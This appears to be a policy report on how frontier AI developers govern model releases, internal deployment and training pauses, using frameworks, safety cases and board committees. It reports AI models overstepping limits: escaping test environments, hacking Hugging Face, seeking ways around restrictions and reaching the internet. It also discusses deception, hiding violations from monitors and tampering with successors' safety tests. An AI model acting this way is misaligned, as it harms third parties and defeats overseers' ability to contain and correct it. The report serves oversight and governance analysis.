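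A shortage of computing power could also explain the decision, since a company might not want to offer a large model that it can't run for everyone. OpenAI charged five times as much for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-6.1 Sol, which suggests that the larger model is considerably more expensive to run. But OpenAI kept selling GPT-6 Astra after it dropped the update, and it released another large model within two months. Unless GPT-6.1 Astra needed far more computing power than those two large models, a shortage does not explain the decision well. A shortage is harder to rule out for Mythos, because Anthropic first offered that model only to a small group.

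Amodei called the six-week pretraining delay "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). By that standard, the four months for Mythos were a very large sacrifice, and the wait for OpenAI's next flagship was a moderate one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also writes that Anthropic has given up revenue or much of its commercial lead "at many points". Outsiders can't test that claim without knowing what the company would have earned otherwise.

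Days before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company, and more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day of the listing, according to Nolan. A company under this sort of pressure may hold back models partly to protect its reputation. Safety findings can still influence a release this way, but only if the public hears about them.

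### Whether the company should decide alone

Jackson thinks OpenAI was probably right to drop GPT-6.1 Astra but should not have been the one to decide. Part of his objection is specific to OpenAI, which had repeatedly failed to contain its models during testing. When its agents got into Australian government medical data, the company apparently took weeks to tell officials. He doubts that a company with this record deserves blind trust about which models are safe.

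Jackson's broader argument would apply even to a company with a perfect record. Every developer gains from having the best model on the market, and one company's restraint does not bind the others. If OpenAI waits, Anthropic might use the time to win its customers, and Google, Meta and SpaceXAI have strong reasons to hurry to catch up. He concludes that governments need the power to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release, because otherwise the public must rely on the good intentions of companies that have "every reason to behave recklessly".

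In June, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and argued that a model's release should be blocked or reversed if the model does not meet high safety standards. He wrote in his November essay that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes this line and supports mandatory testing, but points out that the major companies already test their models and asks what would give mandatory tests real consequences.

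Others would leave release decisions with the companies. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI, said that companies should manage safety risks themselves and that the warnings were turning into a panic, according to CBS News. Tech Trenches argues that government tests, embedded evaluators and waiting periods put smaller competitors at a disadvantage, because Anthropic can easily afford them after its share sale, while a smaller company trying to catch up would pay the same with much less money.

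A government could also judge a model badly. CBS News reports that President Trump has called fears that AI could endanger humanity a "hoax". Officials who share that view might approve a model that its developer's own testers distrust. This is a strong objection to replacing the company's judgment with the government's, but a weaker one to requiring both to approve, because OpenAI could still have dropped GPT-6.1 Astra whatever the officials thought. But if both must approve, a mistaken refusal by either would keep a safe and useful model from the public.

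### The five cases compared

| Case | Finding | Was the criterion public beforehand? | Who decided | What the company gave up | What it released anyway | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's open-weight model, July 2025 | None announced; tests unfinished | Altman cited none | OpenAI | About three weeks | The same model, in August | The published weights |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Cyber abilities too advanced for a broad release | Apparently not | Anthropic | About four months, by Amodei's account | Access for selected partners; Fable 5 in June | System card; partners' experience |
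| GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026 | Critical cyber ability | Yes, but not how strong the safeguards had to be | OpenAI | Some weeks on parts of the release; full cyber access for most users | Astra with limited cyber abilities | System card; some outside tests |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | More deception; weaker respect for the limits of a task | The subject, but not the level | OpenAI | An October launch; 17 to 47 days until the next flagship | GPT-6.1 Sol; later GPT-6.2 Astra | The missed launch, but apparently no scores |
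| Anthropic's hold, November 2026 | Misuse classifiers below its standard | Apparently not | Anthropic | Some launches, with no names or dates | Existing models, including recent updates | Very little |

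## Who decides inside the company, and what can bind them

In all five cases, the company that built the model also decided what to do with it. Within the company, the people who test a model rarely decide whether to launch it. A finding usually goes from testers to advisers, then to an executive whom a board may be able to overrule. When the chief executive wants to launch, the finding can block the release only if someone else has the power to stop it.

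### From a test to a decision at OpenAI

If Heron were an OpenAI model and a tester had just found the hospital attack, staff would write two reports under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The Capabilities Report would describe what the model can do. The Safeguards Report would list the ways it could cause severe harm, the protection against each one and the risk that remains. Both would go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from different parts of the company.

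The group can recommend a launch, ask for more evidence, or call for stronger safeguards or different terms of release. Its recommendations are advisory and are supposed to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may accept the residual risk. That person can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". They appoint the group's members for one-year terms and choose its chair, who has the last word within the group.

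OpenAI's board of directors can reverse the chief executive's decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee gained firmer powers in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to object to the change in return for commitments from OpenAI.

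Under one of these commitments, the committee can require safeguards or halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The committee could therefore stop Heron without proving that the model had crossed a threshold.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also requires a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. This could be stronger than a power to halt, because Heron would have to wait for the committee to agree. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group critical of the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has not disclosed the contract's wording or what it counts as a safety and security decision. Outsiders therefore can't tell which launches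 need approval.

On safety matters, directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, does not sit on the corporation's board but can attend all its meetings. The company's leaders cannot quietly rewrite these terms as they could an internal policy, because OpenAI must notify California's attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority, and disputes about the memorandum go to a San Francisco court.

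The committee has used its power. Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", as quoted by Not For Private Gain. He said the committee's requests for information had also led to delays many other times, and he reported no pushback. This is some of the best public evidence that anyone above the chief executive at a frontier AI company can hold back a release. But the quoted testimony does not name the models or give dates or reasons. The absence of pushback could mean that OpenAI's leaders respect the committee, or that the committee asked for delays only when a delay would do the company little harm.

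Before Kolter testified, experts disagreed about how much the arrangement would matter. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told LAist that the committee was meant to have a "pretty active role." The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Two formal requests for delay are weak evidence against Weissman's claim.

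The committee may also lack the means to use its powers well. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they had dedicated staff. In September 2026, everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board. OpenAI had until late October to name a second director who would serve only the nonprofit. The nonprofit's stake in the company was worth nearly $200 billion, so a delay that hurt the business would also hurt the nonprofit. The directors have to ignore this financial interest when they decide on safety, but nobody can easily check whether they do.

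The committee can only act on findings it hears about. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, OpenAI set out a process in September for its researchers to report misaligned behaviour to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate further. It is not publicly known whether the committee had heard about the earlier escapes from OpenAI's test environments before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

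### Rules that lagged behind the models

OpenAI published a second rulebook, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026, and said at the time that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). The newer document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides.

The newer document forbids deploying a model with more than acceptable residual risk, but the rule is not strict because OpenAI does not give a general figure for acceptable risk in advance. The company relies on a "holistic judgment" even to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Suppose Heron's filter stops 98% of attempts at the hospital attack. Two executives could disagree about whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and both would be following the framework.

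Using judgment is reasonable because a test may be badly designed or miss something an expert notices. OpenAI also says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. Its framework requires a written justification for accepting a risk, including the foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold. For Heron, OpenAI could write that the risk is acceptable only while the filter stops the hospital attack. If a tester then got past the filter, the leaders could not rely on the same justification to launch.

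Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's newer framework a watered-down version of its Preparedness Framework. For example, the Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to work with outside testers in certain cases, while the newer document says only that the company "may" seek their input. The newer framework is broader in one respect, because it covers incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the Preparedness Framework covers harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

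OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires the company to stop further development of a model with Critical cyber abilities until it has specified safeguards and security standards for that level. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before it had such a model, but when it rated Astra Critical on 1 September 2026, its announcement still linked to the 2025 version. The company had paused some of its work on Astra and strengthened the safeguards, but Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI improvised them instead of following standards it had already set. Although OpenAI could reply that nobody can specify every safeguard for an ability no model has yet shown, it still had to set the standard while preparing to launch the model that would have to meet it.

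OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the document dated from December 2023 and that OpenAI thought it no longer fitted its systems. On 28 September, OpenAI was still "working on a framework to codify" its new safety cases for training. In mid-November, it described a safety review before each new stage, which the Safety Advisory Group "may" examine. No rewritten version seems to have appeared by then, so the 2025 framework was apparently still in force. It does not mention the corporation that OpenAI created in October 2025, or the committee's power to halt a release that the thresholds would allow.

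The Financial Times and OpenAI also disagree about the people who apply these rules. The newspaper reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. A spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*). Neither side disputes that separate senior staff now handle biological and cyber risks. OpenAI said they all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. For a finding like the hospital attack, whether the team formally exists matters less than whether someone still combines evidence from different specialists before a launch. Jain could do this, but outsiders can't tell how it works in practice.

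### Anthropic's two officers

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives a central role to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees how the company carries out the policy. Under the versions in force in 2025, staff tested a model, wrote up its abilities and safeguards, and collected internal comments. The two officers then made the final decision and shared it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy around regular risk reports and a published roadmap of safety goals.

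The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect a majority of its directors. They do not approve individual releases. If they thought the chief executive was about to launch a dangerous model, they could appoint different directors, who could then replace the chief executive. This power could deter a reckless chief executive over the years, but it would be a slow way to stop an imminent launch.

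The Responsible Scaling Officer is closer to the decision, but the post is part of the company's management. Jared Kaplan, who took it in 2024, is one of Anthropic's founders. He may find it easier than an ordinary employee would to say no to the chief executive, but he also has a large personal interest in the company's success.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic pledged in its earlier policy to pause the development of more powerful models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It dropped this pledge in the February rewrite and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported at the time.

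Anthropic argues that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe. Its competitors would continue, the least careful of them would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose the ability to study the most advanced models and influence how others handle them. If that is right, keeping the pledge could have increased the danger it was meant to reduce. A company that expects to break a promise under pressure is also more honest if it withdraws the promise first.

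One objection is that the pledge mattered most when competitors were close behind, because a company with a long lead loses little by pausing and hardly needs a promise to do it. Amodei has said that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a condition that requires a significant lead might seldom be met. If every developer will pause only when it is ahead, those that are behind never have to pause. Anthropic also judges for itself how large its lead is.

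The argument from competition is also weaker for releases than for training. A company that stops training falls behind technically, while one that only withholds a finished model loses revenue but can keep studying it and building the next one. Anthropic held back Mythos for about four months from February 2026, and other models in November, so dropping the pledge did not end its restraint. But its leaders could have ended either hold whenever they chose.

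OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its own requirements in an area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities in that area and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the other developer has done, and the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also publicly admit that it is lowering its requirements, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are.

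A hypothetical example shows why the condition about overall risk matters most. Three companies have models that can help with the same attack, and their safeguards stop 99%, 98% and 60% of attempts. An attacker tries each model once, and the outcomes are independent. All three attempts fail with probability 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.60, or 58%, so the attacker has a 42% chance of succeeding at least once. If the most careful company weakens its safeguards so that they stop only 61% of attempts, it is still more protective than the worst company, but the attacker's chance of success rises to 64%. If the second company does the same, the chance rises to 78%.

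If any attack that got past the strongest company's lowered safeguards would also have worked on the weakest model, lowering them would add almost nothing to the risk. OpenAI would have to judge whether this was true, and it would have a commercial interest in the answer. Google DeepMind set a broader condition in its 2025 framework, warning that it might adopt the framework's measures only if other developers adopted similar ones.

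### Google DeepMind and Amazon

At Google DeepMind, a corporate governance body must approve the safety case for a model that reaches a threshold. The February 2025 version of the framework named several bodies that might review the response to such a model, including DeepMind's own AGI Safety Council and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. A group rather than one executive gives approval, but that group is part of the company, and the framework does not make clear who could overrule its decision.

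Amazon, which develops the Nova models, published its framework in the same month. If a model crosses a threshold, the testing team tells the senior vice-president in charge of the team that built it, the chief security officer and legal counsel. Senior leaders review the planned safeguards and the evidence that they work, then make a "go/no-go decision". The chief security officer and the lawyers can raise objections that the model's developers might miss. But the framework does not give either of them an explicit veto, and the senior vice-president who receives the finding is also responsible for delivering the model.

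| Company | Who tests | Who advises | Who decides | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Staff, sometimes with outsiders | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or someone they designate | Safety and Security Committee; board |
| Anthropic | Staff, sometimes with outsiders | Staff who comment on the reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, under the 2025 policy | Board; the trust only by changing the board |
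| Google DeepMind | Staff, sometimes with outsiders | Staff who write the safety case | A corporate governance body | Not clear from the framework |
| Amazon | Staff, sometimes with outsiders | Security and legal executives take part in the review | Senior leaders | Not clear from the framework |

Every company's board can in principle give orders to its chief executive. OpenAI is unusual because a committee has a specific power over releases, and the company cannot materially change that power without telling a public official.

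### What twelve frameworks commit companies to

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared the safety frameworks of twelve companies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They drew up 65 weighted criteria and scored each company on all of them. For each score, they gave quotations from the framework, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement.

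Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers also calculated what a hypothetical company would score if it adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion.

| Area | Median company | Best practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
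| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The gap is widest in risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow much of this from other industries, whereas some of the technical work on frontier models is something nobody yet knows how to do. If so, a company could improve its governance without waiting for new research. But no single company scored 75%, so the figure does not show that any company has made all the parts work together.

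One governance criterion is whether a company has defined how it makes go/no-go decisions. A company could do well on this and still give its chief executive all the power, as long as the procedure is clear. Stelling and colleagues found that it is often unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto. They also found that companies use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major steps, including pausing development. Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which the researchers warn could weaken standards across the industry.

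Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their study has limits. They scored what companies had written, which may be better or worse than what the companies do, and mostly checked whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was. Scoring also involved judgment, and several frameworks, including Anthropic's, have changed since. A low score is still informative, because it is hard to hold a company to a promise that nobody has written down.

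### Five ways to bind the people in charge

Suppose Heron's chief executive has read the tester's report, thinks the hospital attack is unlikely to cause much harm, and still wants to launch on Monday. Several mechanisms might stop the launch, or at least make it harder.

The most direct check is a veto held by someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on the launch. OpenAI's committee comes close to this. A veto would work for Heron only if the committee learned of the attack before Monday and had someone who could explain it, so a rule that sends every serious open finding to the committee would make the veto much more useful. A veto holder who will be blamed for a disaster but get little credit for a successful launch may refuse too often. The company can reduce this problem by limiting the veto to certain severe risks and letting the full board lift it after hearing both sides.

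Another option is to require two signatures. Suppose that when a review finds a real, serious fault, the chief executive would still approve the launch in 60% of cases and an independent second signer would in 30%. If their judgments are unrelated, both sign in only 18% of cases. But if the second signer reports to the chief executive, follows their lead eight times out of ten, and otherwise judges independently, both sign in about 52% of cases, which is hardly better than the 60% with one signature. Requiring a second signature also delays more sound models. If the chief executive approves 95% of the sound models that a review wrongly flags and the independent signer approves 80%, the company holds back 24% of them instead of 5%.

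Requiring leaders to justify an override in writing would not stop a determined chief executive, but it would make the decision harder to hide. Under OpenAI's framework, the company records the Safety Advisory Group's reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of its recommendation. Heron's tester could therefore discover that the leaders had launched against the group's advice. The framework does not explicitly require the leaders to explain why they rejected that advice, or to send that explanation to the committee before the launch. Adding this requirement would take very little effort. The chief executive would have to write down that the company knew about the hospital attack and launched anyway, which would be hard to defend if a hospital were later attacked.

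Internal audit works more slowly. Auditors who report to the board could compare each release with the findings still open on release day and check whether the company followed its own procedure. They would probably be too late to stop Heron. But they could notice that leaders had waived the same rule for six launches in a row, as NASA did with the O-rings, and warn the board before the seventh. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve companies a score of zero for involving internal audit. OpenAI has independent auditors for information security and promises to assess its Frontier Governance Framework at least once a year. Its legal staff help decide what that assessment covers, so the assessment is closer to a compliance review than to an independent audit of release decisions.

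The last option is protected escalation, which lets Heron's tester take her concerns past her managers to the board without risking her job. OpenAI lets any employee raise concerns about possible violations of its framework and promises to investigate them. Anthropic has had a way for staff to report possible violations anonymously. Such a channel needs to work quickly, because an investigation that begins after a launch can't prevent it. It also has to cover decisions that the tester thinks are wrong but that break no rule, such as the chief executive's decision to accept the residual risk when the framework allows it.

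Escalation to the board would have helped OpenAI's directors in 2022, when one of them learned only by chance about Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India. But employees can overload a board with minor complaints, and part-time directors may be unable to tell which of two experts is right. A small technical staff working for the board could sort the reports and question the testers directly.

ITPro reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging an "internal culture" that puts growth and rapid development above safety. If this is true, new procedures alone may not be enough. People who expect to be ignored or punished will not use a reporting channel, and a second signer who shares the chief executive's priorities will usually sign.

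### The person who signs for a batch of medicine

Most of these mechanisms depend on somebody objecting, whereas European medicines law requires somebody's approval. Under Directive 2001/83/EC, every company with a licence to manufacture medicines must have at least one Qualified Person, typically someone with a degree in pharmacy, chemistry or a related subject and at least two years of practical experience. Before a batch can go on sale, the Qualified Person must certify in a register that the company made and checked it in line with the law and the medicine's marketing authorisation.

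Suppose a factory has made 200,000 tablets that a wholesaler expects on Monday. The authorisation requires each tablet to contain between 95% and 105% of the stated dose, but the tests show 92%. The Qualified Person can investigate whether the laboratory made a mistake. If the result stands, they cannot certify the batch, however much the managing director wants to sell it. The managing director could dismiss them, but would then need another Qualified Person willing to sign. The factory must keep the register for at least five years so that inspectors can read it. Authorities can suspend a Qualified Person who is under investigation for neglecting these duties.

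Qualified Persons have this power even though they often work for the manufacturer. The law allows a licence holder with the right qualifications to take on the role personally. Their independence comes largely from a legal duty, their professional standing and the knowledge that an inspector may check their work. An AI company could create a similar post through its own policy, but its leaders could abolish the post when it became inconvenient.

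A more basic difference is that regulators, not the Qualified Person, decide whether a new medicine is safe enough for patients. They base that decision on clinical trials and approve a specification for every later batch to match. A new frontier model is more like a new medicine than a new batch, and it has no approved specification. Testers can measure the dose in a tablet fairly exactly, but a test of a model's dangerous abilities may miss some of them. Qualified Persons also belong to an established profession with many possible employers, while someone who refused to sign for a frontier model would have only a few similar companies to turn to for another job.

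An AI company could still use the part of the role that doesn't require a judgment about acceptable risk. Before each launch, a named person outside the product team would certify that the required tests had covered the version customers would get, that the results had reached the decision-makers, and that no fault on an agreed list of serious faults remained unresolved. For a routine update to an existing model, that person could also check that its behaviour stayed within limits set for the earlier version. They could not certify Heron while the hospital attack was unresolved. To launch on Monday, the chief executive would have to persuade the board to change the list so that it no longer covered a working attack on a hospital.

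## Review before further training and before internal use

Heron's staff began using the model in week −10, but the tester didn't find the hospital attack until day −5. For up to nine weeks, a disgruntled employee or someone with a stolen password might have used the model to produce the same attack. A signature required only for launch, like the Qualified Person's, does not prevent misuse during earlier internal use.

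### What can go wrong before a release

Most companies can test an unfinished product on their own premises without endangering anyone else. But Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compares AI to a new aeroplane that crashes on a test flight and hits people who were not on board. Transformer quoted him in July 2026, just after an AI incident of this kind, in *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*.

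That month, models that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools and data. They also hacked four other services, which Fortune's *OpenAI said it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) does not name. The public had no access to the versions involved, so blocking their public release could not have prevented the attack.

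OpenAI has since tightened its requirements for training, testing and releasing models. The same month, it also disclosed that it had paused its staff's use of an experimental model built to work alone for long periods. NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?* reports that earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often looked for a way around it. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses that the model had used and restored limited access. Staff were already using the model before the pause, so a review before internal use can evidently miss faults too.

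The versions of a model that a company keeps internally can also be more dangerous than the ones it sells. Researchers often test variants that lack the usual protections, and Transformer points out that a malicious employee could misuse one or pass a model's weights to a foreign government. An outsider might also steal the model, and cancelling the release would not prevent either threat.

A model can also influence the development of its successor. Anthropic said in June that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of its code. A model could interfere by altering a few numbers in an experiment or hiding an inconvenient result. Transformer describes this as a possibility but gives no example. If Heron had falsified its successor's safety tests, keeping Heron from customers would not correct those tests.

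Some models never reach a release gate. In a 2026 risk report, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2", which its staff used "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that it appeared to be more powerful than Mythos and that Anthropic had no plans to release it. Anthropic called it one of many exploratory versions that it trains for internal use and evaluation.

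Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in ability. It also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Review before internal use is the last review of such a model before people start relying on it.

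Company rules have been slow to cover unreleased models. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework applies to models the company has released. It covers internal models only "in some cases", and only for the risk that a model gets around human oversight. An unreleased model that a thief could use to attack hospitals would fall outside this framework, though OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would still cover it if its capabilities reached the Critical level.

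### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other industries, including car manufacturing and healthcare, have since adopted them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers should be able to explain in a safety case why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and suggested that they could also use safety cases for decisions about internal deployment.

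In a safety case, the people who want to continue must explain why continuing is safe, and a gap in their explanation is enough to stop them. Had this rule applied to Challenger's last launch, NASA would have needed evidence that the O-rings would seal in the cold.

Every safety case has a claim, evidence, and an argument that connects them. A short one for Heron's first month inside the company might look like this:

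| Part of the case | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Claim | Staff may use this checkpoint of Heron for coding for four weeks, without live internet access |
| Argument | Heron rarely oversteps its limits, a monitor catches it when it does, and network barriers contain what the monitor misses. These protections are unlikely to fail together. Only approved staff can reach the model |
| Evidence about the model | Tests in which Heron could overstep its limits and seemed to be unobserved |
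| Evidence about the monitor | The share of planted violations that it caught |
| Evidence about the barriers | Results of attempts by people and AI agents to break out |
| Evidence about access | Records of who can use Heron or copy its weights |
| When the case lapses | After four weeks, or sooner if Heron changes, gets new tools or commits a violation that the monitor misses |

The argument matters because good evidence about each part can still lead to a wrong conclusion about the whole. Suppose staff give Heron 200,000 tasks in the four weeks and it oversteps its limits in one task out of 10,000, or 20 times. If the monitor catches 95% of violations, it misses one. But the training that taught Heron to commit violations might also have taught it to hide them. If the monitor then catches only half, it misses ten. The company could have correctly measured both the number of violations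 and the monitor's 95% catch rate on planted violations that nobody had tried to hide, and still underestimated the number missed by a factor of ten.

The claim is also deliberately narrow. If an engineer connects Heron to the company's email in the second week, the case no longer covers what Heron is doing, and the company has to extend it or remove the connection.

### A complaint from safety engineers

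In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) of the University of York say they think the AI field has borrowed the name "safety case" but left out much of the substance. They object that work on AI safety cases usually begins when a model is nearly ready to deploy, and that the developer then argues the model is safe because tests found nothing wrong with it. In aerospace, they say, an engine is safe because of careful decisions throughout its design, and testing is only one of many steps.

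For a frontier model, those decisions might include leaving certain material out of the training data to limit what the model knows about biological weapons. Before anyone builds a new kind of model, managers might also consider whether people will still be able to follow its reasoning. A company that starts writing its safety case in the last month can report such choices but can no longer easily change them.

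Feakins and colleagues also found weak arguments in the published examples. In one, the developer claims that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack and cites evidence, but never explains why that evidence is enough. They warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made.

Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI alignment, has a more basic objection. He thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they can distort what people believe, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. This could happen because a team that has to argue for safety may search harder for support than for faults. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. That answers Greenblatt only if the company allows unfavourable evidence in the document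 and gives someone a reason to look for it.

One proposed remedy is for reviewers to read a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues are sceptical because the British defence ministry considered risk cases and rejected them. They also oppose writing a separate safety case for pretraining, since pretraining decisions can affect every later stage. This is awkward for a company that wants a gate before each stage, because it has to decide about pretraining before it knows how the model will turn out. Heron's company could keep a single document and add to it at each gate, so that whoever approves staff access also sees the pretraining team's concerns.

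The comparison with aerospace has limits, because an engineer can usually explain why a particular part makes an engine safer, while AI developers often can't trace a model's behaviour to any one decision. Developers therefore have to rely more on tests to show that a model is safe than engineers do for an engine. But this is also a reason to test earlier and more often, which is close to what Feakins and colleagues want.

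### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed documentation for frontier reinforcement learning runs that would ideally amount to a safety case. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that AI developers could yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of ability.

Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, day-to-day operation and the investigation of misbehaviour. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes several of them:

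- Developers should check the training tasks, partly by hand, so that training does not reward cheating.
- They should measure how often a model recognises that someone is testing it, and set levels that block further progress.
- The automated graders that score a model's work should not see its written reasoning, since the model might otherwise learn to hide its intentions there.
- Developers should keep records of what AI agents do in storage that nobody can alter, and a monitoring system should be able to pause a run automatically.

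These guidelines answer part of the York researchers' complaint because they address how a developer trains a model as well as how the finished model performs. The blocking levels could also make findings binding if a company set them before the run. But a company could follow all the guidelines without making the case that a particular run is safe or explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. The guidelines also apply only to reinforcement learning, so they do not cover a model like Model 2 once staff are using it.

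OpenAI published the proposal during a training pause that ended three days later. By 18 November, it said it had introduced safety cases among its new processes. It does not seem to have published one for the runs it restarted, so outsiders cannot tell whether it followed its own proposal.

### OpenAI's training pauses

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It then checked each type of work before letting it resume. These measures were in addition to the two-week pause in reinforcement learning and the longer hold on the largest planned run. Fortune reports that smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued.

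OpenAI used the two weeks to strengthen its research environments, test them with attacks, and extend its monitoring. It wanted to isolate risky work so that a single breach would not be enough to reach the internet. It also wanted more evidence of alignment from smaller runs before starting the largest one. It announced no score or other measure of success for that evidence, so outsiders could not check whether it had enough.

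Other conditions were stricter. Work involving Astra had to move to the most secure environments, and on 18 August a "significant number" of these jobs had still not moved. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. It also required monitoring for any use of Astra with tools, and for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. Weaker models and work without tools were exempt. Monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored, so a company has a financial reason to keep such exemptions broad.

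The new monitoring system makes a small but important change to the burden of proof. When it raises an alarm about a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Suppose that four out of 100 alarms are real. Within half an hour, staff clear 70 false ones, confirm one real one and can't decide about the other 29, which include three real breaches. Under OpenAI's rule, they pause 30 activities and stop all four breaches, but 26 of the pauses are unnecessary. If they paused only confirmed breaches, they would interrupt one activity and let three breaches continue.

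Another escape happened on 20 September, when a research model in training used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI had only "started implementing" its stronger requirements in August, so the model may have found a part of the system that the company had not yet upgraded. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again, this time for 11 days.

Before resuming training, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its research environments. Some succeeded, finding previously unknown flaws in software that OpenAI used, moving between systems and reaching the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws it found, tightened its network and improved its ability to shut models down. IT之家 reports that a new control system can halt a research job's output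 within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out harder routes, which a very capable agent might be able to exploit. Still, OpenAI gave the public better evidence for this restart than for the end of its August pause, because it described how its own agents had broken out.

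The public heard about the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks later. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety evaluator, had reported on a separate pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that the two groups had not verified the repairs.

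The safety review that OpenAI requires before each new stage also applies to a model's routine move from research to staff use. While a model is in training, the company relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it can't yet be sure of the model's alignment. Staff use gives the model wider access, so the company has to rely more on alignment. OpenAI does not say that the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee must approve the move.

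### Anthropic's waits

In November 2026, Anthropic announced that after training a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Lotz reports that Amodei called the rule experimental and a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Amodei also wants the law to require a longer wait from every frontier developer.

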